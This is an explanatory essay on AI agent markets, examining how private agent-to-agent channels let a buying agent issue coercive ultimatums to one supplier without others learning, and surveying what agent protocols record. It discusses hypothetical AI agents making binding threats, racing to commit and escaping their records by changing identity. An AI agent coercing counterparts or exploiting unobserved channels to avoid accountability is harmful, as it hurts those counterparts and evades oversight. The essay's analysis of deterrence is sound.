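# Recording AI agents' dealings with one another so that reputation carries between counterparts

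## How private dealings split an agent's reputation

An AI agent is an AI system that negotiates, buys, sells or delegates work for someone with little step-by-step supervision. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Its counterpart is the other party to a deal, usually another agent with its own principal. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe an emerging economic layer in which such agents transact too fast for direct human oversight. They expect its first participants to include personal assistants that bargain over things like holiday bookings.

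Markets between people rest in part on reputation. A seller who meets the same customers repeatedly builds a history, and the income that a good history brings is a reason to behave well even where no contract or court requires it. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economics paper on markets of AI agents, describes a trade-off between that future income and what an agent could gain immediately by acting opportunistically. It also warns that many of the mechanisms behind trust in conventional markets may become substantially weaker once agents trade on their own account. The paper is mainly about agents that have no lasting identity, but reputation can also fail when an agent keeps one name for years. If the agent deals with each counterpart over a private channel, it can treat one harshly without the others learning of it. One proposed remedy is a shared record of dealings that later counterparts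 can consult.

### One ultimatum, twenty suppliers

Suppose a manufacturer's buying agent deals with 20 suppliers of similar size. It messages one of them, threatening to drop that supplier for good unless it cuts its price by a fifth within the hour. If the supplier can still cover its costs at the lower price, it will probably agree, because that is better than losing the customer.

The words "for good" give the message its force. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or brings a loss. The commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. A human buyer who announces a final offer can ring back the next day, and experienced sellers know it. Software can remove that option. If the manufacturer has written a rule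 that strikes out any supplier that misses the deadline, and the supplier knows about the rule, the supplier has nobody to persuade to change the decision. This is an aggressive commitment, which means binding oneself to a harsh demand or threat so that the other side has to give way.

Threats of this kind can be hard to make believable. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, points out that verifying a complex commitment often takes the other side's help, and the target of a threat has little reason to help. Cooperative promises should therefore be easier to make than extortionate ones. The post allows an exception for crude automatic mechanisms, which suit destructive threats well. A timer attached to a deletion rule is one such mechanism.

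Pressing a supplier for a discount is ordinary commerce, and plenty of firm bargaining does no harm beyond moving money from one side to the other. Binding the buyer's agent to a rule adds a further risk, because the supplier's agent may have its own rule, such as never conceding more than 10% under a deadline. If the two rules conflict, the account closes and both firms lose a deal at 10% off that each would have preferred to no deal.

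### The race to commit first

Decision theorists have worried about collisions like this since at least 2009. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) states the worry in general form, for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat because that is the best option left, and it threatens others whenever it expects them to yield without retaliating. The first agent to commit can therefore take most of what is at stake. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, but if both do so at once, they crash. Kokotajlo fears that advanced AI systems would rush into commitments without thinking them through. He imagines two systems that each resolve to punish bullies, but have slightly different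 views of what a fair split is, and end up in all-out war when they meet.

Kokotajlo labelled his claims as weakly held, and others have tried to solve the problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025 (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), proposed a solution, but its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument within days. Another reply is that the victim can make the threat unprofitable. Someone who thinks five dollars out of ten is fair, and meets a demand for six, can agree slightly less than five times in six. The demand for six then earns, on average, a little less than a demand for five would have. But this deters only an aggressor that expects it. If a supplier adopted the policy, a buying agent that didn't know about it would still send the same ultimatum.

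Reputation already keeps most people from giving in to threats. Kokotajlo grants that it is the main consideration at ordinary stakes, where even a purely calculating agent will not hand its lunch money to a bully if doing so invites more bullying. He doubts that this restraint would carry over to very powerful AI systems, partly because their threats could be far more devastating and partly because they might not believe that other powerful agents are around to exploit weakness. A buying agent that haggles over components faces ordinary stakes, where reputation is most useful. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends unique identifiers for agents, on which others could build reputation systems like those of online marketplaces, to establish trust without commitment devices that somebody could misuse.

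In the Center on Long-Term Risk post's game-theoretic account, reputation works when interactions repeat or when possible future trading partners can see an agent's history, and it encourages agents to keep their commitments. A buyer that follows through on every threat to drop a supplier is also keeping its commitments. Reputation will therefore discourage the ultimatum only if later suppliers learn that the agent made it and dislike that it did.

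Present-day language models do not seem especially prone to ultimatums. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several frontier language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same multi-player bargaining games. The language models traded conservatively. The statistical agents made aggressive proposals that other players often rejected, yet they gained the highest surplus of any group. These were trade proposals, not binding threats, so the result bears only indirectly on the buying agent. But a principal who picks agents by the money they bring in would have had reason to prefer the aggressive ones. Training may also make language models more aggressive. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites a 2023 experiment by Fu and colleagues in which repeated play and self-critique made language-model agents bargain more aggressively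 in a simple negotiation game.

### What the other nineteen suppliers would do

An agent with many counterparts arguably has reason to hold back, because the other nineteen suppliers would hear of the ultimatum and change their terms. They might ask for payment in advance or refuse to hold stock for this customer, and some would pad their quotes to leave room for the next forced discount. If the buyer spends the same amount with each supplier, a 20% discount from one saves it 1% of its total bill, and the other nineteen would cancel that saving by raising their prices by just over 1%. The size of the penalty in practice depends on the market, but the more counterparts an agent has, the more it puts at risk by mistreating any one of them.

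Reputation restrains an agent from mistreating one counterpart only if the others hear of it. Suppose a buyer's agent negotiates with twenty suppliers, each in a separate private channel, and gives one of them an ultimatum. That supplier now considers the buyer dangerous, but the other nineteen have seen only polite correspondence and prompt payment, and they quote accordingly. This is reputation segmentation, in which counterparts hold different pictures of the same agent because each sees only its own dealings. The ultimatum doesn't affect what the other suppliers charge, so reputation no longer restrains the agent. The agent can also press the suppliers that depend on it most while staying courteous to those that could walk away.

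Private dealing removes a reason for buyers not to threaten, and it also removes a reason for suppliers not to give in. In Kokotajlo's lunch-money case, the reputation that matters is the victim's reputation for not giving in. A supplier that refuses the buyer's ultimatum in private loses the account without earning that reputation, because no other buyer saw the refusal. A supplier that gives in may assume that nobody else will know.

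Suppliers gossip at fairs and over lunch, and some of that gossip will survive the move to software. But a supplier that conceded a discount has reasons to keep quiet. Its contract may forbid disclosure, and other buyers who hear about the discount will ask for one. If it does complain, the other nineteen suppliers have only its word for what happened, and some of them compete with it.

Game theorists classify repeated games by what the players can observe about past play. Under perfect monitoring, every player sees every move. Under public monitoring, every player sees the same signal, which may be noisy, as a market price is. Under private monitoring, each player receives its own information and cannot tell what the others have seen. The 20 suppliers face an extreme form of private monitoring, in which each knows its own dealings with the buyer exactly and nothing about anyone else's.

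Private monitoring leaves suppliers unsure what the others know, as well as what the buyer has done. Suppose one of the nineteen finds out about the ultimatum. It can protect itself by raising its quote, but if the other eighteen have not heard, it may lose the business to them. The suppliers can punish the buyer jointly only if each knows that the others know.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) simulates this split view with AI agents that trade goods over many rounds. In each round, an agent sees a lifetime summary of trades and defections for its own trading partners, and a detailed breakdown of the last five rounds with each. It also sees average exchange rates across the market, but not other agents' private negotiations. The market average would be of little use to suppliers in that position. If one of 20 equal suppliers cut its price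 by a fifth, the average would fall by one per cent, with nothing to show who forced the cut. The simulated agents can also send public messages, the equivalent of a supplier's complaint at the trade fair.

Memory between two parties does have some effect. *Diagon* (2026) describes a test market in which AI agents post tasks and pay other agents to do them. The agents formed repeated trading pairs far more often than chance would produce, though no rule told them to, and the payment history of the agents that posted tasks correlated strongly with their final wealth. The correlation doesn't show how much of that wealth came from paying fairly, and the paper notes that repeated trade did not remove all underpayment. Still, the results fit the idea that counterparts drift away from those who treat them badly. The buying agent therefore has to reckon with the anger of the supplier it pressed,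 but that matters little when it was threatening to end the relationship anyway and nineteen other suppliers are still quoting.

### Who can read the log

Engineers and vendors use "observability" for several arrangements that differ in who can read the result. A claim that agents' dealings are observable therefore means little unless the reader knows which arrangement it refers to.

The record of a private dealing is most often an operator trace, a log that a company keeps of its own agent and that outsiders cannot see. If a manufacturer's agent wins a discount by giving suppliers an ultimatum, the manufacturer can open its trace, find the ultimatum, and see which instruction produced it. If nobody at the company intended the agent to behave that way, the trace is how they would find out and stop it. But if the company is pleased with the discount, the trace does not restrain the agent,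 because the suppliers cannot read it.

A record held by both parties is stronger. The manufacturer and the supplier each keep a copy of what passed between them, most usefully as a two-party receipt, a statement of what was offered and done that both sides sign. The supplier could take this receipt to a court or an arbitrator, and the manufacturer could not easily deny having sent the message. Systems built for confidential bargaining may well keep no record beyond these copies. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) describes agents that run on their users' own devices and bargain strictly in pairs, and it counts audit trails among the core requirements for uses such as property sales and legal settlements. It also acknowledges that the system cannot stop two parties from colluding elsewhere and using their agents to generate a trail. Even an honest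 trail doesn't help the other nineteen suppliers unless somebody passes it on to them.

Only a shared record that later counterparts can consult limits segmentation. If a supplier that has never had trouble with the buying agent can check the record before quoting a price, Monday's ultimatum affects Tuesday's terms. The record need not be public or contain prices, but it must reach enough of the agent's counterparts and have enough coverage, meaning the share of the agent's dealings it includes. In the 2026 market simulation, the experimenters can switch on a reputation mechanism that adds scores to what each agent sees. A shared record gives similar information to suppliers who would otherwise have only their own correspondence.

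Sharing reputation between counterparts also has drawbacks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls reputation "dual-use", since an agent could also become known for carrying out threats even at a loss to itself. The report describes this strategy as less viable in many cases, because the agent has to absorb those losses and then escape punishment for the threats. It also warns that the monitoring behind a reputation system raises serious privacy concerns.

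Someone has to build such a record. Tomašev and colleagues observe that no single party may have access to the global state of a system whose agents belong to many different people and organisations. Those agents do share a protocol, which is a set of rules for communication that specifies which messages exist, what each must contain, and which may follow which. A protocol lets software from one maker work with software from another, much as email passes between rival providers. Tomašev and colleagues name two such standards for agents, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) and the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

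The protocol is an attractive place for a shared record because its rules apply to every agent that uses it, whoever built the agent. A logging feature in one company's product covers only that company's customers, but if the protocol required a signed entry for every final demand with a deadline, the record would cover the manufacturer and all 20 suppliers. A supplier with an hour to respond would then not have to decide whether to complain.

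## What agent protocols record today, and which way they are heading

A supplier that took no part in a dealing between two agents can learn about it only from records outside those agents' own systems. Some protocols in use in late 2026 leave no such records, while others leave a public record of the payment. None of the widely used ones leaves a public record of how the agents bargained.

### One exchange over A2A

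Google announced the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in April 2025 as a common way for agents from different makers to find each other and hand over work. That June it gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. In August 2026 A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also looks after MCP (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). Neither foundation carries the agents' messages. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, notes that A2A has no central operator, and *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) classes it as point-to-point, unlike BCS, a protocol that coordinates participants through a central service. A central service could keep one log of everybody's dealings, whereas A2A messages can go straight from one company's server to another's.

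Suppose the manufacturer's buying agent uses A2A to send its ultimatum to a supplier's agent. The buying agent is then the client, and the supplier's agent is the remote agent, which does the work the client wants done. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, divides the protocol into four kinds of object: agent cards, tasks, messages and artifacts.

The exchange begins with the agent card, a small file that the remote agent publishes, usually at a fixed web address. It gives the agent's name, the skills it offers, where to reach it and how to log in. Any other supplier can fetch a public card, but none of its 14 fields holds a history of past dealings. Only the agent that takes on work needs a card, so a buying agent can negotiate without publishing one. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) adds that a provider may sign its card cryptographically, which lets readers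 check who published it and whether anybody has altered it. A correctly signed card can still contain false claims.

Next, the buying agent sends a message, which can hold text, files or structured data. The ultimatum would be a line or two of text. A2A's guidance for companies, in a copy from June 2025, requires encrypted connections for all production traffic, so nobody on the network between the two firms can read the message. The guidance also keeps the sender's identity out of the message and puts login credentials in the headers of the web request. A supplier that saves only the message therefore has no record of who sent the threat, and needs its server logs to tie it to the manufacturer. If the supplier's agent accepts callers without a login, which Guirao Aguilera and colleagues say the specification permits, even those logs may not show who called.

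The supplier's agent can answer with a single message, and the exchange may then end without a task. Otherwise it opens a task, a unit of work with its own identifier, history and state. The task can pause while the agent waits for more information, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. A supplier that gives in might mark the task as completed and attach the lower quote as an artifact, A2A's word for what a task produces. A supplier that refuses might mark it as rejected, but neither state shows that there was a threat.

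The remote agent keeps the task, and the client can ask for it again. Version 1.0 added an operation that lists tasks by conversation or state. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the second part of Ghumare's guide, explains that before this, a client that lost its task identifiers also lost the work. The remote agent's owner largely decides how long tasks are kept. Ghumare's sample server holds them in memory, so it loses them when it restarts. The manufacturer and the supplier may each end up with a copy of their exchange, but neither has signed it, so it falls short of a two-party receipt. The other 19 suppliers can fetch the supplier's card.

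A2A is also designed so that agents stay opaque to each other, sharing no memory, tools or internal plans. A shared record could still work, because later suppliers need to know what the buying agent demanded and what it did afterwards, but not how it reasoned. The messages show both its demands and its later actions, but they stay with the two firms involved.

### Tracing, and what it is for

The same guidance does recommend distributed tracing, in which each request carries an identifier so that engineers can follow it from one program to the next. It also advises companies to keep detailed logs on both sides and audit trails of significant events. A2A's guidance makes encryption a "must", the term Internet standards use for requirements, and tracing a "should", the term for recommendations. Even if the manufacturer and the supplier both follow the advice, the identifier means nothing to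 an outsider, though it helps the two firms match their logs if they agree to compare them.

A2A also allows extensions, which are optional additions to the core protocol that an agent declares on its card. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes one for traceability. An agent that supports it produces a structured log called a ResponseTrace, in which each step is a call to a tool or to another agent. If the called agent also supports the extension, its trace can sit inside the caller's, showing the whole chain of calls.

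This is useful for finding out why a job went wrong, but not for building reputation. In the ultimatum case, the manufacturer could see which systems the supplier's agent consulted before it gave in, but the other suppliers would learn nothing about the manufacturer.

Extensions could still carry a better record, since anyone can define an extension. *Anumati* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to show that they have accepted one another's terms of use, works entirely through the extension points that A2A and MCP already have. Each participating agent adopts it by installing a library, without waiting for a new version of either standard. A shared record could start the same way, but a buying agent that doesn't want its ultimatums recorded can leave the extension out.

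Eon, a cloud data firm, put three specialist agents behind A2A. It found that by default the protocol conveys neither the identity of the person asking nor enough about where an answer came from for a second person to check it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. Eon put the user's identity into an identifier meant for grouping messages and wrote an extension to carry the missing source information. The identity workaround is enough for Eon because it runs both ends of the exchange. A manufacturer and a supplier would first have to agree on such a convention.

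### Tool calls, payments and checkouts

MCP connects an agent to tools and data, such as a stock database. A supplier might also let customers' agents request quotes through a tool on its MCP server. The supplier would then see each request and could choose whether to keep it. Duraphe points out in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, a September 2026 article for an association of privacy professionals, that MCP has no built-in standards for tracing or logging. MCP's July 2026 release did let companies decide centrally which agents may reach which systems, but the resulting list of permissions doesn't show what an agent did with them.

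The July release also made each MCP request self-contained, so any available server can handle the next one, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) explains. This helps with heavy traffic, but it means anyone reconstructing a long negotiation may have to collect entries from every server that handled part of it.

Payment protocols record more. With x402, developed by the crypto company Coinbase, a server answers an agent's request with a price and the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent signs an authorisation to transfer the money, almost always in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar. A third party called a facilitator then checks the payment and settles it on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read.

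An x402 payment appears on the ledger only as a transfer. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the request, the price and the facilitator's part leave no separate mark, so the payment looks like any other USDC transfer of the same type. An outsider can see that one address paid another a certain amount, but not what the payment bought or whether the payer had threatened to leave. The facilitator sees more. *Hardening x402* (2026) points out that every payment request includes the item's web address, a description and a reason, all in plain text, and that these go to the paid server and then to the facilitator. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) puts x402 at about 130 million transactions by May 2026, with three facilitators handling most of the volume. Those three could build a broad picture of who buys what, but only from deals that ended in payment, so it would omit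 a supplier that refused an ultimatum and lost the account.

Agents can use A2A's extension mechanism to advertise that they support Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which records a user's consent to a purchase in a mandate. The mandate provides strong cryptographic evidence of that consent, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). A merchant could produce it if the user later disputed the charge. The mandate concerns the user's instructions to their own agent, so it wouldn't show how the agent treated the merchant while they negotiated the terms.

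Two further standards connect shoppers' agents to merchants' checkouts. PPC Land, a trade news site for digital advertising, describes both in its account of a July 2026 opinion from the French competition authority. Under Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a merchant publishes a file of its capabilities on its own site. Google's *Developer’s Guide to AI Agent Protocols* explains that UCP can run over ordinary web requests, MCP or A2A. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, a merchant applies to join a programme and submits its product catalogue. Under either standard, the merchant has the order, which it needs to make the delivery, and a payment company has the payment, but other merchants see neither.

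Some retailers let agents in through a gateway. Walmart announced one in October 2026 that gives approved agents from ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Muse access to its stock and checkout. AI Central's *The Alexa Exception* reports that customers will be able to authorise each agent separately, cap its spending and track its purchases apart from their own. Walmart must therefore be able to tell which agent made which purchase.

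The closest thing to a shared record is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain that Stephens and colleagues mention. It sets up public registries of agents' identities, reputation and validation that any later counterpart could consult. Somebody has to write each entry, however. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* measures what people have written there so far.

The table compares these arrangements where firms follow the standard and add nothing of their own.

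| Arrangement | What it leaves behind | Who holds it | Who can read it | Is logging optional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | Agent card; messages, task states and artifacts | The card's publisher; for the rest, each firm's own systems | Anyone, for a public card; the two firms, for the rest | Yes |
| A2A traceability extension | Steps that the answering agent took | The answering agent and its caller | Those two firms | Yes |
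| MCP | Tool calls and their results | Operators of the agent and of the tool server | Those operators | Yes |
| x402 | A token transfer; the item's address, a description and a reason | The blockchain, for the transfer; the paid server and the facilitator, for the details | Anyone, for the transfer; the server and the facilitator, for the details | No for the transfer; yes for the details |
| AP2 | Evidence of the user's consent | Parties to the payment | Those parties, and whoever settles a dispute | No, once firms adopt mandates |
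| UCP and ACP checkouts | Orders and payments | The merchant and the payment company | Those companies | Hardly, since merchants need the order |
| Retailer's gateway | Purchases by each agent | The retailer | The retailer, and customers for their own agents | The retailer decides |
| ERC-8004 registries | Entries on identity, reputation and validation | A public blockchain | Anyone | Yes |

### How much use the protocols get

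The Linux Foundation reported in April 2026 that more than 150 organisations supported A2A and that Google, Microsoft and Amazon had built support for it into their cloud platforms. But public deployments are rare. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 agent cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a count by the directory APIs.io, lists 421 providers that serve a card, of which 258 conform to version 1.0 of the specification. According to a picture caption in Rijo's article, only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A, but the caption doesn't name the firms or give a source, so the figure is weak evidence.

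Both card counts miss agents whose owners give their cards directly to partners or list them in a private registry, because the scans cover only public addresses. The Linux Foundation names supply chains and financial services among the sectors that use A2A, and many of those agents probably belong to firms that already do business together. If so, the scans understate A2A traffic, and outsiders often can't tell that the agents exist.

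MCP has spread much further. By February 2026 its developer kits had reached 97 million downloads a month, and developers had published more than 10,000 servers, according to AI Central's *Protocols in Production*. Downloads overstate use, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. The Agentic AI Foundation measures use more directly, and reports that ChatGPT users' agents made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January. One consultancy, Emerton Data, uses MCP heavily but not much A2A so far, according to TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*. That suggests agents are still mostly fetching data for their own principals, with little bargaining between companies.

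Consumers rarely use AI agents to buy things. In the week of Halloween 2026, people booked 320 million Uber rides and AI agents booked four, according to TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off*. DoorDash reported several hundred agent orders, compared with billions of orders a year in total. A scan of more than three million websites in May 2026, four months after UCP's launch, found the protocol on 26 of them, according to PPC Land. However, AI Central reports that new orders from AI sources on Shopify, which provides online shops for merchants, rose by nearly 200% in a year, though a person may still complete an order that starts with an AI recommendation.

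Agents deal with one another so little that few habits have formed for recording those dealings. Merchants are still waiting to see which standards win. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 finance and risk decision-makers at UK online retailers and found that uncertainty about which standards to adopt was the most common obstacle to preparing for agent customers, mentioned by 39%.

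### Why dealings may stay private

A developer who builds an agent from A2A's standard parts gets a channel that outsiders can't read, and making any of its traffic visible takes extra work. Later standards may not change this. *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements* (Reddy, Sarker and Yao, 2026) is an early draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It lists nine requirements common to all agent traffic, including encryption and mutual authentication, but none calls for a record of what the agents agreed. The draft mentions auditing as something a mediator between agents and outside systems can do.

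A shared record also takes money and effort, and the firms that would pay for it aren't the ones that gain most. Someone has to run the store, and every participant has to install and maintain software. The benefit goes largely to suppliers who deal with the buying agent later, since the supplier that received the ultimatum has already lost its 20%.

Trade secrets are probably the strongest reason. A log of offers would show what each supplier charges and how low it will go, which its rivals and other customers would like to know. Firms that adopted A2A partly because it lets agents cooperate without exposing their internals are unlikely to share their prices. Privacy is another reason to record less. A2A's guidance advises firms not to put unnecessarily sensitive data in their messages, and *Hardening x402* proposes a filter that removes personal information from payment details before they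 leave the agent. Both measures are sensible, but they leave less in the record for later counterparts to use.

### Why logging may spread anyway

Money is the most likely reason for firms to keep better records. When an agent orders the wrong thing, somebody has to bear the cost, and each party will want evidence that it wasn't at fault. Walmart's returns policy covers purchases in which an agent failed to act as intended, so Walmart has a direct interest in knowing what the agent did. AP2's mandates serve the same interest. The Payments Association calls liability in agent commerce unresolved, and firms that don't know who will be liable have good reason to keep any records that might help them later. Laws also require some firms to keep logs.

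Firms also need records to control their own agents. Duraphe observes that most enterprises assume they could find out what an agent did and who authorised it, until an incident makes them check. Julie Linn Teigland of the professional services firm EY asked TechTarget whether coordinating agents amounts to accountability or only to transparency.

Intermediaries may do more for logging than any protocol, because an operator that carries everyone's traffic can record it without anyone else's agreement. In advertising, for example, buyers' and sellers' agents are meant to negotiate with each other. PPC Land reported in August 2026 that the industry's two rival agent protocols overlap on 13 functions, including price negotiation, agent identity and registries, human approval before spending, and reporting. Advertising space already passes through platforms that match buyers with sellers, so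 those platforms may end up holding much of the record.

The companies that supply the agents may also see a lot. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held over 84% of the global AI agent market in May 2026, according to figures PPC Land quotes from the French authority. If the manufacturer and its supplier both rent agents from the same company, that company's servers may process both sides of the conversation. Consumer chatbots make up much of that market, though, and contracts with business customers often limit what a provider may keep or use.

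### The case for designing agent markets

Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by whether somebody designed them or they emerged on their own, and by permeability, meaning how easily events inside them affect the human economy and the reverse. They expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless something changes, and they argue against leaving the outcome to chance.

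One of the paper's concerns is speed. Automated trading is thought to have set off the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden collapse in share prices, and the paper predicts something similar in bargaining between agents, which it calls high-frequency negotiation. Agents might haggle thousands of times in the time a person takes to read one offer, and small advantages in computing power could add up to large differences in what their users pay. The paper therefore recommends putting guardrails in place beforehand, including auctions to allocate scarce resources and "mission economies" that direct agents towards public goals. It also recommends verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed claims that others can check, and technical and legal infrastructure for oversight.

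One of its examples, in which a robot offers to pay a nearby robot to do a job, comes close to a shared record. The second robot buys a market summary from a better-informed third agent to help it judge whether the price is fair. The third agent could use blockchain records to prove how much information it has traded, and so how much its advice can be trusted. The suppliers could use a similar service if its records covered how buyers bargain as well as what they pay.

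The argument for designing markets early is persuasive about timing, because firms will resist a new logging rule more once their systems and contracts depend on private channels. But the paper also gives a reason to doubt that early design will happen. Permeability depends on everyone's choices, so changing it means solving a collective action problem. A shared record faces the same problem, since each firm would like to read the others' entries without contributing its own. Logging alone would also prevent less than the flash crash example might suggest. Trading venues kept detailed order records in 2010, which helped investigators work out what had happened but did not stop the crash.

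### Where the next supplier could see the ultimatum

Most of the pressure to log comes from parties that want records for their own use, and they could get those records without the other 19 suppliers learning anything.

Businesses that trade directly with each other will probably use private channels. The manufacturer and its suppliers already know each other, have confidential contracts and can connect their agents without an intermediary. Each side will probably keep good logs of its own dealings, but suppliers will still be unable to compare theirs. This would change if a large customer or an industry body made signed receipts a condition of doing business, but nothing in A2A currently encourages firms to adopt them.

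Large retailers will almost certainly log purchases, because they need the records for deliveries, refunds and fraud checks. UCP and ACP don't work together, and Amazon blocks most outside agents from its site, so each retailer will probably see only its own logs. This lack of sharing matters less for ultimatums, since shops mostly sell at listed prices.

An operator that matches many buyers with many sellers, as in advertising or procurement, will hold a nearly complete record of dealings on its own service. The operator decides, for commercial reasons, whether to show counterparts any of it. It seems more likely than not to share some summary, such as a rating or a rate of cancelled orders, because sellers prefer platforms that warn them about bad buyers. It may be less willing to publish complaints about its largest customers.

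Markets that settle on a blockchain are already partly visible, though with x402 only the payment can be seen, not the bargaining before it. Agents that trade through public registries such as ERC-8004's could show later counterparts much more, if enough of them write entries. If the manufacturer's 20 suppliers sell to it directly, a protocol would have to supply the shared record. If they sell through a platform, most of the record will already exist, but the suppliers would have to persuade its owner to show it to them.

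## How much must be visible to restrain an agent, and when visibility backfires

To discourage ultimatums, a shared record would have to make agents expect to lose more than they gain by issuing one, but it would not have to catch every one. How complete the record must be depends on how other counterparts react to it, and some reactions would make harsh acts more profitable.

### The condition for restraint

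Suppose a harsh act brings an agent a one-off gain G. Afterwards, each deal with a counterpart that knows about the act costs the agent L, for example because the counterpart quotes a higher price. The agent cares less about later deals than about the present one, since money now is worth more than money later and the business may end. It values a loss in the next deal at a fraction d of the same loss today, a loss in the deal after that at d², and so on. If every later counterpart knew, the losses would add up to

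L × (d + d² + d³ + ...) = L × d/(1 − d).

In practice some acts never reach the record and some counterparts never look. Let q be the share of harsh acts that reach the record, and r the share of counterparts that consult the record and believe it. On average the act then costs the agent q × r times the full amount, so it does not pay when

q × r × L × d/(1 − d) > G.

Say the manufacturer's buying agent gains 100 from its ultimatum, in thousands of dollars, and later loses 10 on each deal with a supplier that knows. If d is 0.95, then d/(1 − d) is 19 and the full penalty is 190, almost twice the gain. But if the agent spreads its deals evenly over 20 suppliers and only the victim knows, just one later deal in 20 costs it anything, and the penalty shrinks to 9.5. Over private channels the ultimatum earns more than ten times what it costs. For a record to outweigh the gain, q × r must exceed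 100/190, or about 0.53. (The victim knows whether or not the record works, and counting its reaction separately lowers the figure to about 0.50.)

The product of q and r can be too low to deter an ultimatum even when both are fairly high. If 70% of ultimatums reach the record and 70% of suppliers check it, the product is 0.49 and the ultimatum is still profitable. If only half the suppliers check, even recording every ultimatum is not enough.

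The threshold also moves a good deal with the other assumptions:

| Assumptions | Full penalty | q × r needed |
|---|---|---|
| L = 10, d = 0.95 | 190 | 0.53 |
| Suppliers react twice as strongly (L = 20) | 380 | 0.26 |
| Suppliers react half as strongly (L = 5) | 95 | No record is enough |
| Agent expects a longer future (d = 0.99) | 990 | 0.10 |
| Agent expects a shorter future (d = 0.9) | 90 | No record is enough |
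| Entries appear only after ten more deals (d = 0.95) | 114 | 0.88 |

An agent set up for one large purchase has little future business to lose, so a record will hardly restrain it. A delay in recording also weakens the restraint, because the agent keeps its old terms until the entry appears. At d = 0.95, a delay of 13 deals is enough to make the ultimatum profitable, even if every supplier then reads the entry.

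In the formula, q is the coverage of harsh acts, which may be much lower than the coverage of all dealings. A firm might log every routine order and make its threats by telephone. Its overall coverage could then be 99% while q was zero.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that only harsh acts produce bad entries. Suppose errors and malicious complaints also produce bad entries for a fraction f of a well-behaved agent's deals. Deterrence then depends on q − f rather than q, because good behaviour no longer guarantees a clean record. With q and r both at 0.8, the record in the example still works when f is 0.1, because 0.7 × 0.8 is 0.56. It fails when f is 0.15, because the product is 0.52. Suppliers that keep finding false entries will also stop believing the true ones, which lowers r.

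The formula also assumes that the agent is choosing between one harsh act and none, but software can send all 20 suppliers the same ultimatum within a second, before any of them can read about the others. The agent would gain up to 2,000, and if suppliers then charged it 10 more per deal, it would lose 190. The penalty grows with the number of later deals but not with the number of victims, unless readers of the record treat 20 ultimatums as much worse than one. Similarly, if the record shows only whether an agent has ever issued an ultimatum, an agent that already has a bad entry faces no further penalty for issuing another.

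Even a very small record can link one deal to the next. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) models players who each interact twice, once when young and once when old. A one-bit record of the first interaction is visible only to the next partner. Because such a record has value for only one later interaction, it would be worth 0.95 × 10, or 9.5, in the buying agent's case, so it would deter only small temptations.

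A longer record can also restrain an agent less than a short one. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2023) models a patient seller facing a stream of customers, each of whom sees how often the seller shirked in its last K sales, but not in which ones. Online marketplaces publish such counts; eBay's covered the previous six months. When K is larger, more customers see each lapse, but each customer gives it less weight. If the seller shirks once every K sales, a customer who sees one lapse puts the chance of another in the present sale at about 1/K. With K at 20 that is 5%, which may be too low to drive the customer away, in which case the seller can keep shirking once every 20 sales.

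Pei finds that customers are sure of doing nearly as well as possible only if K is below some cutoff. The model assumes that a few sellers always behave well and that high effort is less of a burden for the seller when customers trust it, so it doesn't give a cutoff in months for agent markets. It does suggest that one ultimatum among 500 courteous deals would worry suppliers very little.

A small firm that sells nearly everything to one manufacturer won't risk raising its quote, whatever it reads. If half of the 20 suppliers are in that position, the average L falls from 10 to 5, and no record is enough to restrain the buyer. The independent suppliers do give the captive ones some protection, because the penalty comes from whoever reads about the act, not from its victim. However, a large supplier that reads about an ultimatum to a small one may conclude, perhaps rightly, that the buyer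 would never try the same with a firm that can walk away, and so see no reason to charge more.

Finally, the formula assumes that the agent can't escape its record by taking a new name or hiding entries. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) finds that when long-lived players choose which signals about their past to disclose, they almost always do what benefits them most in the short run.

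### Counting defections in a large population

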